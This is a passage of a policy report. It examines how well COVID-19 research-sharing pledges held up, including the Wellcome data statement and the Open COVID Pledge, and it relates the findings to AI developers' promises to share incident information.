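# Research-sharing pledges among rival firms: what lasted after COVID-19, and what would make AI developers' promises credible

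## What rival firms promised in 2020, and what it means for a promise to last

A research-sharing pledge is a public promise to share something, or not to enforce a legal right over it, made without negotiating with each beneficiary. Technology companies had made such promises about their patents for years before 2020. Ehrnsperger and Tietze (2019), in *Patent pledges, open IP, or patent pools?*, collected 60 pledges from 80 organisations, 47 of which concerned information and communication technology. COVID-19 brought the practice into medicine on a large scale. In the first half of 2020, scientific publishers promised free access to papers on the disease, computer companies opened their patents to anyone fighting it, a ventilator maker released its design files, and supercomputer owners gave researchers time on their machines.

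Many of those who made the promises were normally competitors, and each gave up, at least on paper, something it could have sold or withheld. How long the promises lasted, and why some lasted longer than others, is relevant to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have begun promising to share information about dangers with one another, and it is unclear how much their rivals should trust these promises.

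On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the coronavirus outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern", a legal status for extraordinary events that threaten other countries and may need a coordinated response. There were then 83 known cases outside China, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). The next day the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published the first pledge, *Sharing research data and findings relevant to the novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*.

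On 2 December 2020 the United Kingdom became the first western country to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine (UK government, *COVID-19 vaccine authorised by medicines regulator*), and deliveries began the following week. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. COVID-19 was still spreading, but WHO's committee report (2023) describes it as no longer an unusual or unexpected event.

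Western regulators first approved a vaccine in December 2020, which changed how much a promise could cost. *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19* (2024), by Jorge Contreras, a law professor who helped to organise one of the largest pledges, lists twelve pledges and free licences, all made before that month. Anyone who promised vaccine technology that year therefore did so before the value of the promise was clear.

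### Patents, licences, pledges and pools

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. For a period of generally 20 years from the filing date, nobody else may commercially make, use, import or sell the invention without the owner's consent, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The right applies only in countries or regions where a patent office has granted it, and the owner is mainly responsible for finding infringers and suing them. In return, the owner must publish the invention in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, so a patent gives the owner control over the use of information that anyone can read.

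Labrador Diagnostics tried to use that control early in the epidemic. It held patents that had belonged to the failed blood-testing firm Theranos, and on 9 March 2020 it sued two makers of diagnostic equipment, alleging that COVID-19 test kits then in development infringed those patents. The publicity was terrible, and by 17 March Labrador's parent company, Fortress Investments, was offering free licences to anyone testing for COVID-19.

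A licence is the owner's permission to use the invention on stated terms, which usually cover the purpose, territory, period and price. The parties negotiate most licences privately. With a public licence, common in open-source software, the owner publishes the terms, and anyone who keeps to them has permission without negotiating.

Contreras's earlier table lists the legal form of the same twelve promises, and half were pledges with no licence attached. Harvard, MIT and Stanford promised to sign free licences quickly, but separately with each applicant. Medtronic, a ventilator maker, issued a public licence along with its design files. A manufacturer that relies on a pledge without a licence may have only a press release to show a judge, whereas a licensee has the owner's written terms.

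In a patent pool, several owners combine their patents. According to WIPO's *Standards and Patents*, members can typically use every patent in the pool, outsiders can take a standard licence, and the members divide the fees by an agreed formula. Pools require lawyers, negotiation and a permanent administration. Health experts discussed them during the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and the influenza outbreaks of 2006 and 2009, but Contreras reports that nobody formed one. In May 2020 WHO opened a pool-like scheme for COVID-19 technology, which received few or no contributions. A pledge is much easier to set up, which partly explains why firms in a hurry preferred it.

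Most of the 2020 pledges had an end built in, which was rare in earlier ones. Ehrnsperger and Tietze found a time limit in only 3 of the 60 earlier pledges they studied. Of the 12 pledges from 2020 in Contreras's table, 8 end with the outbreak, the pandemic or the WHO emergency, or on a calendar date. Three have no known duration, and one, from a genomics institute at Berkeley, runs for the life of the patents. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since Contreras includes copyrights and negotiated licences, but the gap is wide. The fact that a 2020 pledge is over therefore does not show that anybody broke it.

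Even when a pledge has no time limit, the owner keeps the patent. Ehrnsperger and Tietze suggest this may be why firms pledge patents instead of abandoning them, since an owner who abandons a patent can never again charge for it or seek an injunction.

### The four kinds of promise

Patents were only part of what organisations offered. The promises of 2020 fall into four kinds, and the table gives one example of each.

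| What they promised | Example | Who promised | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and data | Wellcome's statement, January 2020 | Publishers, research funders, universities and a few drug companies | Readers everywhere, and WHO as soon as authors submitted a paper |
| Patents | Open COVID Pledge, April 2020 | Intel, then Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and others | Anyone working to diagnose, prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 |
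| Know-how | Licences for the antiviral drug remdesivir, May 2020 | Gilead Sciences | Five generic drug makers in Egypt, India and Pakistan |
| Computing power | COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, March 2020 | IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, US national laboratories and universities | Researchers whose proposals the consortium accepted |

Know-how is practical knowledge not covered by a patent, such as the steps of a manufacturing process, that somebody has to teach or hand over. Teaching takes staff time, so firms choose whom they teach. Gilead's arrangement is, strictly, a set of negotiated licences rather than a pledge, which is typical of know-how sharing. A patent pledge requires no teaching, because a firm keeps it by not suing. Free access to papers costs a publisher some subscription income, and computing time cannot be reused.

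Firms made most of these promises to the public at large. Publishers compete fiercely for papers, but their concessions benefited readers rather than rival publishers. The technology companies in the Open COVID Pledge mostly opened patents in fields where they had little to lose. IBM, for instance, pledged a patent on a chemical treatment for viruses, though it sold nothing in that market.

Promises to makers of the same product were much rarer. Over a hundred organisations signed the Wellcome statement, over a hundred joined a Japanese patent declaration and more than thirty joined the Open COVID Pledge. Against those numbers, Contreras's list has five companies that clearly opened something to others making the product they themselves sold, and most of the five kept the opening narrow:

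- AbbVie stopped enforcing its patents on the HIV drug Kaletra, a candidate treatment, within days of Israel's decision to import generic copies.
- Smiths Group offered its ventilator designs only to members of a consortium that the UK government had assembled.
- Gilead confined its five licensees to 127 low-income countries.
- Medtronic opened its ventilator files to anyone who registered, on condition that users shared their modifications.
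- Moderna promised not to enforce its patents against other makers of COVID-19 vaccines while the pandemic lasted.

The count is approximate because some of the Japanese pledgers sold COVID-19 tests and may also have been helping their competitors. Still, the list is short, and Moderna, which had promised the most to direct rivals, was suing two of those rivals by August 2022.

### Five ways a pledge can end

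Pledges can stop mattering in several ways, so asking only whether they lasted is too blunt. Five terms cover the cases.

A pledge *expires* if it ends at the date or event written into it. The Japanese declaration ran for as long as the WHO emergency, so on its standard terms it expired on 5 May 2023. A pledge is *retracted* if its maker withdraws it before the stated end. Whether Moderna retracted its pledge is disputed, because the company rewrote it in 2022, when the pandemic was, on most readings, still going on.

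Other pledges are *unperformed*, meaning that they formally remain in force but the promised sharing does not take place. Oxford University's pledge comes close to this. In April 2020 the university announced that it expected licensees of its COVID-19 technology to sell at or near cost, but in August it reportedly gave AstraZeneca an exclusive vaccine licence with no pricing constraints. Contreras calls this an apparent abandonment, though he also records the defence that low-income countries received large numbers of doses at a modest price.

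A pledge is *unused* if the offer is open but has no known takers. There may still be takers nobody knows about. Contreras could not find out how many licences, if any, Harvard, MIT and Stanford had signed under their scheme, because that information does not appear to be public. Medtronic at least had a list of everyone who downloaded its files. A pledge that doesn't require registration is easier to use, but its maker may never learn whether anyone used it.

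Finally, a pledge is *succeeded* when a standing institution, rule or habit takes its place and does the same job. The Wellcome statement is a modest successor, since it renewed a 2016 statement on data sharing in health emergencies and its signatories said they meant to apply the same principles to similar outbreaks in future. Renewing a promise at each epidemic is a weak habit, though, and a funder's rule that grant-holders must publish openly would be a stronger successor.

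One pledge can carry more than one of these labels, and two invented cases show why that is useful.

Suppose a maker of ventilator valves announces on 1 April 2020 that it will not enforce its patents against anyone until WHO ends the emergency. It sues nobody, and as far as anyone can tell, no hospital or workshop ever copies a valve. WHO ends the emergency on 5 May 2023, and the pledge expires. The company fully kept its promise for three years, but apparently nobody used it.

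Now suppose that twenty competing journals promise that, until the emergency ends, they will post every COVID-19 manuscript online on the day it arrives. When the emergency ends on 5 May 2023, they are free to stop. By then authors expect the service and the editors have built it into their software, so the journals continue it and extend it to every disease. This pledge expires on the same day as the valve maker's, but a broader practice replaces it.

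Neither promise was in force on 6 May 2023, and neither had been broken, but only the journals' promise changed anything. Counting the promises still in force, or the ones broken, would not show this difference.

There are at least three ways to measure how long a pledge lasted, and they can give different answers for the same pledge. One is how long its text bound the maker. This is easy to determine for pledges tied to the WHO emergency, but several promisors, including Oxford and the three American universities, tied their terms to "the pandemic", and WHO does not declare pandemics over. On 5 May 2023, Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said at the WHO press conference (2023) that WHO would not announce an end to this one, and that most pandemics truly end when the next begins. A promise "for the pandemic" could therefore have ended that day, still be in force, or have ended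 whenever its maker thought the pandemic was over. AstraZeneca had promised to sell its vaccine at no profit for the duration of the pandemic, and Contreras, in an earlier survey, describes a debate over the company's apparent discretion to declare the pandemic over before health authorities would.

The second measure is conduct, meaning what the pledge's maker and its intended users did. The valve maker never sued, but that is weak evidence because it may never have had anyone to sue. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep, or be forced to keep, once keeping it means giving something up. An unused pledge is never tested this way, so later observers can learn very little from it about what the company would have done if a rival had started selling cheap copies.

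The last measure, and the hardest to establish, is a pledge's effect, meaning what happened that would not have happened without it. Contreras argues that pledges can open up a field even when inventors have never heard of them, because the lack of enforcement itself encourages people to build things. That is plausible, but by this reasoning a pledge gets credit even when the owners never intended to sue. Contreras accepts that the impact is difficult to quantify. The journals' case has a similar weakness, because publishing may have been moving towards early posting anyway. Comparing the twenty journals with others that never signed would show whether it was.

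### Why compare this with AI

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which a model or its safeguards fail in a way that causes, or could soon cause, serious harm. Suppose one developer discovers a technique that bypasses its model's safeguards and gets the model to help with an attack. The same technique may work on competitors' models. Those competitors need to know the technique, the signs that somebody is using it and the fix that worked. All of this information is private and would reveal the developer's weaknesses to its rivals. As in early 2020, competitors have to decide under time pressure whether to share private information, before anyone can work out what they will lose by sharing it.

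A promise by AI developers to share research would resemble some of the 2020 promises more than others. Patents are already public, so a patent pledge gives permission to use an invention but no new information. An AI developer would have to share the information itself, so its promise would be closer to the 2020 promises on know-how and unpublished data. Such promises take work to keep, and Gilead made its promise on know-how to five companies it chose.

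The AI case is also harder because a developer that discovers an incident may be the only party that knows about it. For the firms that made pledges in 2020, WHO publicly announced when the emergency began and, later, when it was over.

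## Promises to open up papers and data

By signing the statement that Wellcome published on 31 January 2020, 160 organisations eventually agreed to "work together to help ensure" five things:

- Journals make every peer-reviewed paper on the outbreak open access at once, or "freely available at least for the duration of the outbreak".
- Journals send findings to WHO as soon as authors submit a paper, with the authors' knowledge.
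- Authors post their findings as a preprint, a public draft that has not yet gone through peer review, before a journal publishes them, and explain where the underlying data are.
- Researchers share interim and final data, with the protocols they used to collect them, as rapidly and widely as possible.
- Authors know that journals will not turn a paper down because its data or a preprint are already public.

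A publisher could meet the first commitment in two ways. It could make a paper open access, which means the paper is permanently free to read and has a licence that lets others copy and reuse it. Or it could keep all its rights and lift its paywall only until the outbreak ended.

Most signatories did not do research. Chiarelli, Loffreda and colleagues (2022), in *From intent to impact*, counted 40 publishers and journals among them, including the five largest publishers, and 29 research funders, but only 13 organisations that carry out research. The third and fourth commitments were therefore promises about the conduct of researchers, most of whom had not signed. Publishers and funders could encourage researchers to share, or make sharing a condition of publication or funding.

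The 2020 statement renewed a shorter and firmer one that Wellcome had issued in 2016, during the Zika outbreak. In the 2016 statement, journals promised to make all their Zika content free to access, with no end date, and funders promised to require the researchers they paid to set up ways of sharing data quickly. The 2020 statement added promises about preprints and about reporting to WHO, but it allowed free access to end and replaced the funders' promise to require sharing with a joint promise to help it happen. Only one of the organisations that Wellcome approached declined to sign.

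The commitment to WHO was the first to end. *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis* (Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Research on Research Institute, includes several publishers' own accounts of what they did. Hindawi sent WHO the relevant manuscripts until WHO, inundated, asked it to stop. Staff at eLife forwarded papers by hand for an initial period. Springer Nature stopped by mutual agreement on 26 November 2020, almost two and a half years before the emergency ended. It would be unfair to call this promise retracted, since WHO, which it was meant to help, agreed to end it.

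### The 2022 evaluation

Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, had all signed the statement before they commissioned Chiarelli and colleagues to evaluate what it had achieved. Science-Metrix, which did the statistical work, belongs to Elsevier, another signatory. Because these organisations had an interest in favourable results, the unfavourable findings are easier to believe.

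The evaluators began with a theory of change, a map of the steps by which an action should produce its result, with a hypothesis to test at each step. An organisation signs, changes its policies and tells its authors or grant-holders, who then release papers and data sooner. Public health bodies use the papers and data, and the habit of sharing outlasts the emergency. To test these steps, the team reviewed more than 130 publications, interviewed 16 people and surveyed all 160 signatories, 55 of which replied. The interviewees were people who were available and willing to talk, and the signatories that did not reply may have had less to report.

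Science-Metrix used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in papers connected with signatories to the change in other papers, because organisations that sign such statements may have been more open all along. The control was research on other human viral respiratory diseases, such as SARS and MERS. In one cautious version of the calculation, a preprint preceded 2% of signatory-connected papers on the control diseases and 11% of those on COVID-19, a rise of 9 percentage points. Among other papers, the figure rose 4 points, from 1% to 5%. The difference between the two rises, 5 points, is the estimated effect of signing. The estimate is sound only if both sets of papers would have changed by the same amount without the statement.

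The table gives the raw shares for COVID-19 journal articles, along with the evaluators' judgement after they had applied this method.

| Share of COVID-19 journal articles | Signatories | Non-signatories | Effect of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to read in any way | 92% | 82% | Uncertain |
| Free on the publisher's site, without an open licence | 35% | 14% | Likely gain |
| In a journal that publishes only open-access papers | 38% | 58% | Loss relative to non-signatories |
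| Preceded by a preprint | 12% for journals, almost 20% for funders and research organisations | 5% | Likely gain of 5 to 29 points |
| With a statement on where the data are | 42–45% | 42–45% | None found |
| Naming a data repository, among articles with such a statement | 22–24% | Under 5% | Impossible to estimate |

Free access was already so common among signatories that they had little room to improve. In one version of the analysis, 94% of their papers were free in the control group and 99% for COVID-19, compared with 84% and 100% for non-signatories. Because the method compares these increases, it makes signing appear to have reduced free access. The statement probably did increase the number of articles that publishers opened on their own sites without a licence. The five largest publishers account for most of these articles, since the share among signatories falls from 35% to 7%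 without them.

The best evidence that the statement worked comes from preprints, whose use rose more among signatories than among others in every version of the calculation. Even so, most COVID-19 papers never appeared as preprints. The evaluators could not attribute any improvement in data sharing to the statement. Signatories' authors were much more likely than others to name a repository, but the gap may have been just as large before 2020.

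Even for preprints, Chiarelli and colleagues called the statement's effect only "likely", with good reason. Their method removes stable differences between the two groups, but it cannot separate the statement's effect from that of signatories' other decisions about the pandemic. In the survey, 87% of respondents said one reason they signed was that the statement matched their existing COVID-19 work, and one interviewee described it as "preaching to the choir". Some signatories had made similar promises during the Zika and Ebola outbreaks. Other appeals for openness circulated in the same months, including an open letter on data in April 2020.

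The records were also incomplete, so the evaluators could establish whether a signatory was involved for only 37% of COVID-19 journal articles and 13% of preprints. Nobody had decided in January 2020 what to measure, so the evaluators had to design their tests afterwards.

### Counting the shared data

Waltman and colleagues asked whether the research community as a whole had done what the statement described. Their team included staff from several signatory publishers, so it was partly judging itself. It found about 150,000 peer-reviewed COVID-19 publications from January 2020 to April 2021. About 90% were free to read, and the team judged the commitment to free access largely fulfilled. It could identify a preprint for only 5%, though it thought the true figure was a little higher. It judged the commitments on preprints and data unfulfilled.

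Waltman's 5% is lower than the evaluators' figures for signatories, probably because it covers every journal and discipline, including the many papers with no known link to a signatory.

Both teams named one large exception, the genome of the virus. Chinese scientists released the first sequence within days of identifying the virus in January 2020, whereas the equivalent step for SARS in 2003 took almost three months. The academics whom Chiarelli and colleagues interviewed credited the 2020 release with making rapid vaccine development possible. It came before the Wellcome statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. Laboratories shared later sequences mostly through GISAID, a database founded in 2008 for influenza. Its users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that deposited the data and ask permission before republishing it. Some scientists complain that these conditions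 hinder research, but the conditions give laboratories a reason to deposit data.

For other kinds of data, the published counts depend heavily on what each team accepted as sharing. *Open data and data sharing in articles about COVID-19* (Strcic, Civljak and colleagues, 2022) was the most laborious check. It covered all 897 COVID-19 preprints that appeared on medRxiv and bioRxiv, the main preprint servers for medicine and biology, between 19 January and 30 March 2020. For 699 of them (78%), the server's web page had a field describing the data. That figure means little, because medRxiv makes every author fill in the field, and one author used it to say that the data were for sale. Only 234 of the manuscripts themselves (26%) contained a statement about data.

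The team then checked the 283 preprints whose authors had indicated that their data were accessible. It found raw data or code for fewer than half of these (133, or 15% of the whole sample). When the team wrote to authors who had not visibly shared data, 66 of the 478 replied. Many of them explained where the data were, so the 15% may be somewhat too low. The preprints also date from the first two months after the statement, when few institutions had had time to change their rules.

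*A descriptive analysis of the data availability statements accompanying medRxiv preprints* (McGuinness and Sheppard, 2021) covered more papers but did not check whether the data were actually available. It classified the statements of 3,938 preprints on all medical subjects, from the server's opening in June 2019 to 1 May 2020. According to these statements, 23.1% of the preprints had open data. The most common statement was that data were available on request, which earlier research had shown to be untrue in most cases.

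The more useful part of their study follows 151 of these papers from preprint to journal, so the authors and data stay the same while the rules change. Of the 57 papers published in journals that required open data, the number describing open data rose from 19 (33.3%) as preprints to 35 (61.4%) on publication. Of the 94 published in other journals, it rose from 19 to 21. Authors who chose the stricter journals were more open to begin with, but that cannot explain why they became more open on publication. The sample is small, and 22 of the 57 papers still did not describe open data, mostly because the data were in an access-controlled archive or the law restricted their release.

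Whether a preprint was about COVID-19 affected data sharing much less than a journal's rules did. Larrègue, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19: Where is the data?*, used a keyword search to compare the data statements of 7,394 COVID-19 preprints on medRxiv with those of 5,350 preprints on other subjects. The two groups were about equally open. Only 11.2% of the COVID-19 preprints declared their data available, while 42.8% offered them on request, compared with 52% of the other preprints. The team concluded that the Wellcome statement "had little effect". That is slightly too strong, because medRxiv had signed the statement and both groups were posted there, so the comparison would miss any improvement that reached all of its authors.

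Later counts found no improvement. *Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints* (Collins and Alexander, 2022) searched preprints up to June 2021 and found no sign of open data or code in 79% of those on medRxiv and 67% of those on bioRxiv. The largest count, *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles* (2024), covered 257,341 full-text articles from January 2020 to April 2023 and detected shared data in 8.1%. That sample included letters and reviews, which often have no new data to share, so the rate among studies that did have data is probably higher.

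Psychology is a counter-example. *How the pandemic affected psychological research* (2024) found that authors shared data in 52.6% of COVID-19 articles and 48.9% of articles on other subjects from the same period, compared with 16.3% of articles from before the pandemic. A promise limited to COVID-19 research cannot explain most of that rise, which looks like a change across the discipline.

### Bronze open access

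Large publishers kept the promise of free access mostly through what librarians call bronze open access. The paper is free to read on the publisher's website, but no licence lets readers reuse it, and the publisher can end free access at any time without asking the author.

San Torcuato, Bautista-Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking Openness and Topic Evolution of COVID-19 Publications January 2020-March 2021*, measured how common this was. The study took 95,605 COVID-19 publications from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and looked up each one in Unpaywall, a service that records where papers are free. Some 94.1% were open in one form or another, and 44% of those were bronze. The other forms are harder to reverse:

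- Gold papers, 32% of the open ones, appeared in journals that publish only open-access papers.
- Green papers, 14%, were free as copies in a public repository.
- Hybrid papers, 9%, appeared in subscription journals, whose publishers charge a fee to open a single article.

Overall, 42% of the open papers had no licence. The share was 47% at Elsevier, 53% at Wiley and 43% at Springer, the three largest publishers.

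The 94% figure therefore combines permanent access with access that publishers could end when they liked. *How covid-19 bolstered an already perverse publishing system* (Clark, 2023), a feature in the medical journal *The BMJ*, quotes the bibliometrics scholar Vincent Larivière as saying that most journals kept their commercial rights and simply took down a paywall. A notice at the end of the article makes it free for the duration of the pandemic "or until otherwise determined by BMJ", so BMJ could end free access sooner. BMJ had signed the Wellcome statement, under which free access to its COVID-19 research was to last at least as long as the outbreak.

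Bronze access was still very useful while it lasted, because a doctor who looked up a paper in April 2020 needed only to read it. The lack of a licence mattered later, to anyone who wanted to reuse the papers in bulk or rely on finding them again.

### After the emergency

Chiarelli and colleagues reported in June 2022, eleven months before WHO ended the emergency, that several publishers had already begun to bring back paywalls. This was a breach if those publishers had signed the statement and the papers were about COVID-19, since nobody could plausibly have called the outbreak over by then. Chiarelli's team names no publisher and gives no number, so it is impossible to tell how often this happened. Clark found in March 2023 that Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley were still keeping their COVID-19 papers free.

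Lemke, Dorsch and Peters (2023) tried to measure the change in *Post-pandemic changes in the adoption of OA models*. They took 191,117 COVID-19 papers and 48,614 cancer papers from 2020 and 2021, and compared how Web of Science, a citation database, classified them in April 2022 and April 2023. The bronze share of the COVID-19 papers fell by 6.46%, while green rose by 6.99% and gold by 5.54%. The bronze share of the cancer papers hardly changed.

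This does not look like a mass return of paywalls, because the share of papers with no known free version also fell in both groups. The researchers suggest that one possible reason for the rise in green is that authors were depositing copies of papers they had already published. They had not yet traced what happened to individual bronze papers, so some may have closed while others opened. *The State of Bronze Open Access in Web of Science*, Lemke and Peters's study of 3.9 million bronze publications, describes the causes of bronze access as uncertain in general. More importantly, the second snapshot came a few weeks before the emergency ended, so the comparison can't show what publishers did after their promises ran out.

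Many of the publishers that signed the Wellcome statement had also agreed to deposit their COVID-19 papers, on terms that allowed reuse, in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles run by the US National Library of Medicine. The library's *Update on Access to Coronavirus-Related Articles in PubMed Central (PMC) COVID-19 Collection* (2023) reports that more than 50 publishers had contributed over 350,000 articles by 29 August 2023. The licence terms on some of these articles expired when governments ended their emergency declarations.

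Most of the collection stayed where it was. Several publishers kept their articles readable but ended permission for bulk download and reuse, and the library told anyone who had built a dataset from those articles to update it. Others removed articles, each now replaced by a message giving the reason and a link to the PubMed record, though the publisher's own site may still offer the text. The library released lists of the articles in both groups but gave no totals in its notice.

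The publishers who withdrew articles or rights kept to the terms they had set, so these promises expired. The withdrawals still hurt researchers who had built text-mining tools on the collection, because they had to remove material they had been free to use for three years.

There are also fewer new COVID-19 papers to open up. *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* counts over 700,000 published from 2020 to 2024, with a sharp decline after 2022.

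### Whether the habits survived

Chiarelli and colleagues used the same method to test the earlier Zika statement. Between 2016 and 2020, a preprint preceded 7% of the Zika papers connected with signatories, compared with 2% of other Zika papers. Authors mentioned depositing data in 7% of the signatories' papers and 3% of the others. By 2020, however, signatories' papers on other mosquito- and tick-borne viruses had reached the same levels, although the statement had never covered them. The evaluators concluded that the statement probably had an effect in 2016 and 2017 and none after 2018. They found no clear effect on free access, even though the Zika journals had promised it without an end date.

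They doubted that the Zika result could be used to predict what would happen after COVID-19, since the later statement covered far more of the relevant research and had larger effects. The Zika result is also less discouraging than it first appears, because the signatories did not return to their earlier practices and lost their advantage only because research on the other viruses caught up.

The evidence on preprints since 2020 is mixed. Clark reports that submissions to medRxiv rose tenfold within two months of the first reported cases and levelled off by mid-2020. ZBW MediaTalk's *Open Access During the Pandemic* (2023) reports initial signs that preprints have become an established type of publication in the life sciences. It also describes a loosening of the Ingelfinger rule, the principle that medical findings should be peer reviewed before anyone publishes them, which the fifth commitment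 in the Wellcome statement targeted. But ZBW's *COVID-19 pandemic has no impact on scientific publication behaviour* reports that a German research project found publication practices "resistant to external shocks". Both can be true if the pandemic briefly sped up a slow change that was already under way.

The journal eLife has a lasting rule on preprints. It made them the default for all submissions in March 2020, and since July 2021 it has reviewed only papers already posted as preprints. The rule covers every subject and has no end date, so the end of the emergency did not affect it. In terms of the five outcomes, eLife's promise succeeded. Chiarelli and colleagues, writing a year after the second change, reported finding no compulsory preprint rules. Since they missed eLife's, they may have missed others.

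Data sharing seems to have changed less. The 8.1% figure from the largest count covers the whole period up to April 2023. Psychology is the only field in these studies with a large rise.

### A promise that nobody monitors

Signatories could do nothing with little risk of being noticed. Most of the 12 funders that answered the evaluators' question on monitoring said they had not checked whether they were meeting the commitments. Some assumed that if publishers complied, the researchers they funded would too. Publishers checked more often, for example by tracking what share of their articles had a preprint, but Springer Nature found it hard to monitor authors systematically across more than 3,000 journals. Neither group had penalties for authors or grant-holders who ignored the statement.

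The evidence that the commitments on preprints and data failed for lack of monitoring is weaker than it seems, because signatories largely kept the commitment on free access, which had no formal monitor either. A publisher can lift a paywall on its own, and any reader can see whether it has. Sharing data takes work by thousands of researchers, and checking whether they have done it means opening the files one at a time, as Strcic and colleagues did. Free access was both easier to deliver and easier to check, and the record cannot show which of these mattered more.

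A second difficulty is that the signatories that monitored most did not get the best results. Publishers monitored more than funders, yet a preprint preceded only 12% of articles in signatory journals, compared with almost 20% of articles backed by a signatory funder or research organisation. Researchers with such backing may work in fields where preprints are more common, but the comparison does not support the idea that monitoring is enough to change what authors do.

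There is better evidence for requirements. In McGuinness and Sheppard's sample, authors became much more open only in journals that made open data a condition of publication, and even there the condition did not bind everyone. The Wellcome signatories could have imposed the same condition, but few did. Hindawi tightened its policy for COVID-19 papers so that authors had to deposit their data in a public repository, but at the end of 2021 it was still changing its journals' workflow to put this into effect.

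Monitoring would have helped evaluators judge whether the statement was worth making. If the signatories had agreed in early 2020 to record a few figures, such as the share of their papers with a preprint or a data deposit, the evaluators would have had comparable numbers from each of them instead of having to reconstruct who was involved from incomplete funding records. Chiarelli and colleagues recommend setting up a monitoring framework within weeks of any future statement. They expect that specific targets would deter some organisations from signing, but that the rest would achieve more overall. They have no direct evidence for this, and it would be hard to get, because the organisations most willing to accept targets are probably those that would have shared their research anyway.

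## Patent pledges with a built-in end

The patent pledges of 2020 were easier to keep than the Wellcome promises on data, because patent owners only had to refrain from suing. The difficulties were getting firms to pledge important patents and finding out whether anyone used them.

### How the Open COVID Pledge worked

Contreras and other lawyers, engineers and researchers began work on the Open COVID Pledge in March 2020 and launched it on 7 April. To join, an organisation first published a short statement, which the organisers supplied in *Make the pledge to share*, promising its intellectual property "free of charge for use in ending the COVID-19 pandemic". It then published a licence with the exact terms, either one of the organisers' standard texts or its own. According to the pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the promise was legally enforceable only on the terms of the licence.

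The standard licences were public, so users did not have to sign anything, pay anything or notify anyone. They allowed any use of the patents for diagnosing, preventing, containing or treating COVID-19, and they applied retroactively from 1 December 2019 to protect work that had begun with the outbreak. A manufacturer could use a pledged sensor in a COVID-19 test, but using the same sensor in an influenza test would infringe the patent. The licences gave only permission, so owners did not have to supply designs, materials or advice.

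Contreras describes four requirements that shaped the design in *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19*:

- A court had to be able to enforce the promise, both against the firm that made it and against anyone who later acquired the patents.
- The patents had to be open to as many users as possible, which ruled out exclusive licences.
- The terms had to be light enough that owners would accept them.
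- The pledge could not extend beyond the pandemic, either in the uses it allowed or in how long it lasted.

Two lawsuits show why the designers worried about later owners. Labrador's patents came from Theranos. Swirlate IP, which began suing makers of ventilators and blood glucose monitors in April 2020, used a wireless patent that had once belonged to Panasonic. A pledge that binds only the original owner gives users little protection if the owner can sell the patent to a company that makes its money by suing. Yet none of the standard licence texts mentions later owners, so a user would probably have had to rely on the general rule that a buyer takes a patent subject to existing licences. Someone who began using the patent after the sale might have had a weaker case.

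The licences also had a "defensive suspension" clause. If a user sued the pledging firm for infringement, or threatened to, the user lost permission to use the patents and the firm could enforce its own patents in response. Few large technology companies would have given up this protection, because they hold patents partly as a defence against such suits.

### The end date

Summaries of the pledge give different end dates. In an earlier survey, Contreras gives the term as the pandemic plus a one-year "ramp-down period", while the later chapter describes it as ending with the pandemic or on 1 January 2023, whichever came first. The licences are clearer, but there was more than one version.

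The first, *OCL-PC v1.0* (2020), dates from 31 March 2020 and has no fixed end date, lasting until one year after WHO declares the pandemic over. Intel, the first large company to join, would not use it as written. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who had worked on an early draft, compared the two texts in *Open COVID Pledge* (2020), which shows what Intel changed on 7 April. Intel's version ended on 1 January 2023 at the latest, excluded the commercial sale of computer chips, its main business, and required users to prove on request that they were complying.

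Ten days later the organisers published version 1.1 of the standard licence with the same cut-off date as Intel's. According to the archived text in *Info About Licenses* (2020), it too lasts until a year after WHO's declaration, "but in any event not beyond January 1, 2023", unless the owner chooses to extend it. The organisers said they set the date because some firms would want more certainty about when the licence would end.

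WHO never declared the pandemic over, so licences on version 1.1 expired on the fixed date, 1 January 2023, four months before WHO ended even the emergency. Users never got the extra year that was meant to let them sell their stock or negotiate a paid licence. They had known the final date since April 2020, however, whereas users of a promise "for the pandemic" could not know when it would end. Anyone who adopted version 1.0 unchanged may still be bound by it. The organisers name the Fabricatorz Foundation and Intel as adopters of that version, although Intel's licence has the cut-off.

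Version 1.1 also made it easier for a user to lose permission, a change the organisers did not point out. Under version 1.0, a user lost permission by suing the pledging firm over something related to COVID-19. Under version 1.1, a suit over any intellectual property is enough. A maker of test kits that sued IBM in an unrelated software dispute could have lost the right to use IBM's patents in its kits. The organisers describe the changes other than the end date as not substantive, but this one clearly was.

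The organisers held firm on some points. Their July 2020 rules, in *About the Licenses*, exclude licences that banned commercial use, capped prices, required users to report or ended before 1 January 2023. But they had listed Intel's licence as compatible with their own despite its exception for chips, although compatible licences were supposed to be no more restrictive than the standard ones. To get large firms to join, the organisers had to accept limits on scope and time, and Intel's terms suggest that firms were least willing to compromise on the products they sold.

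### Who joined, and with which patents

Amazon, Facebook, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Microsoft and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, followed Intel within two weeks. By mid-June 2020 the pledge had more than thirty pledgors, which together held an estimated 500,000 patents. Of these pledgors, 26 were companies and 26 were based in the United States. Ten months later, when American University's law school took over running the pledge, its announcement, *PIJIP Assumes Stewardship of the Open COVID Pledge* (2021), gave the same estimate, so most pledgors seem to have joined in the first ten weeks.

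The figure of 500,000 includes all the patents held by IBM and Seagate, a maker of data storage equipment, and most of those probably had little to do with the virus. Contreras considers an accurate inventory impossible, so he rates how much firms pledged in each of five product categories from *Crisis-Critical Intellectual Property* (Tietze and colleagues, 2020).

| Type of product | Pledged through the Open COVID Pledge | Pledged through all the 2020 pledges |
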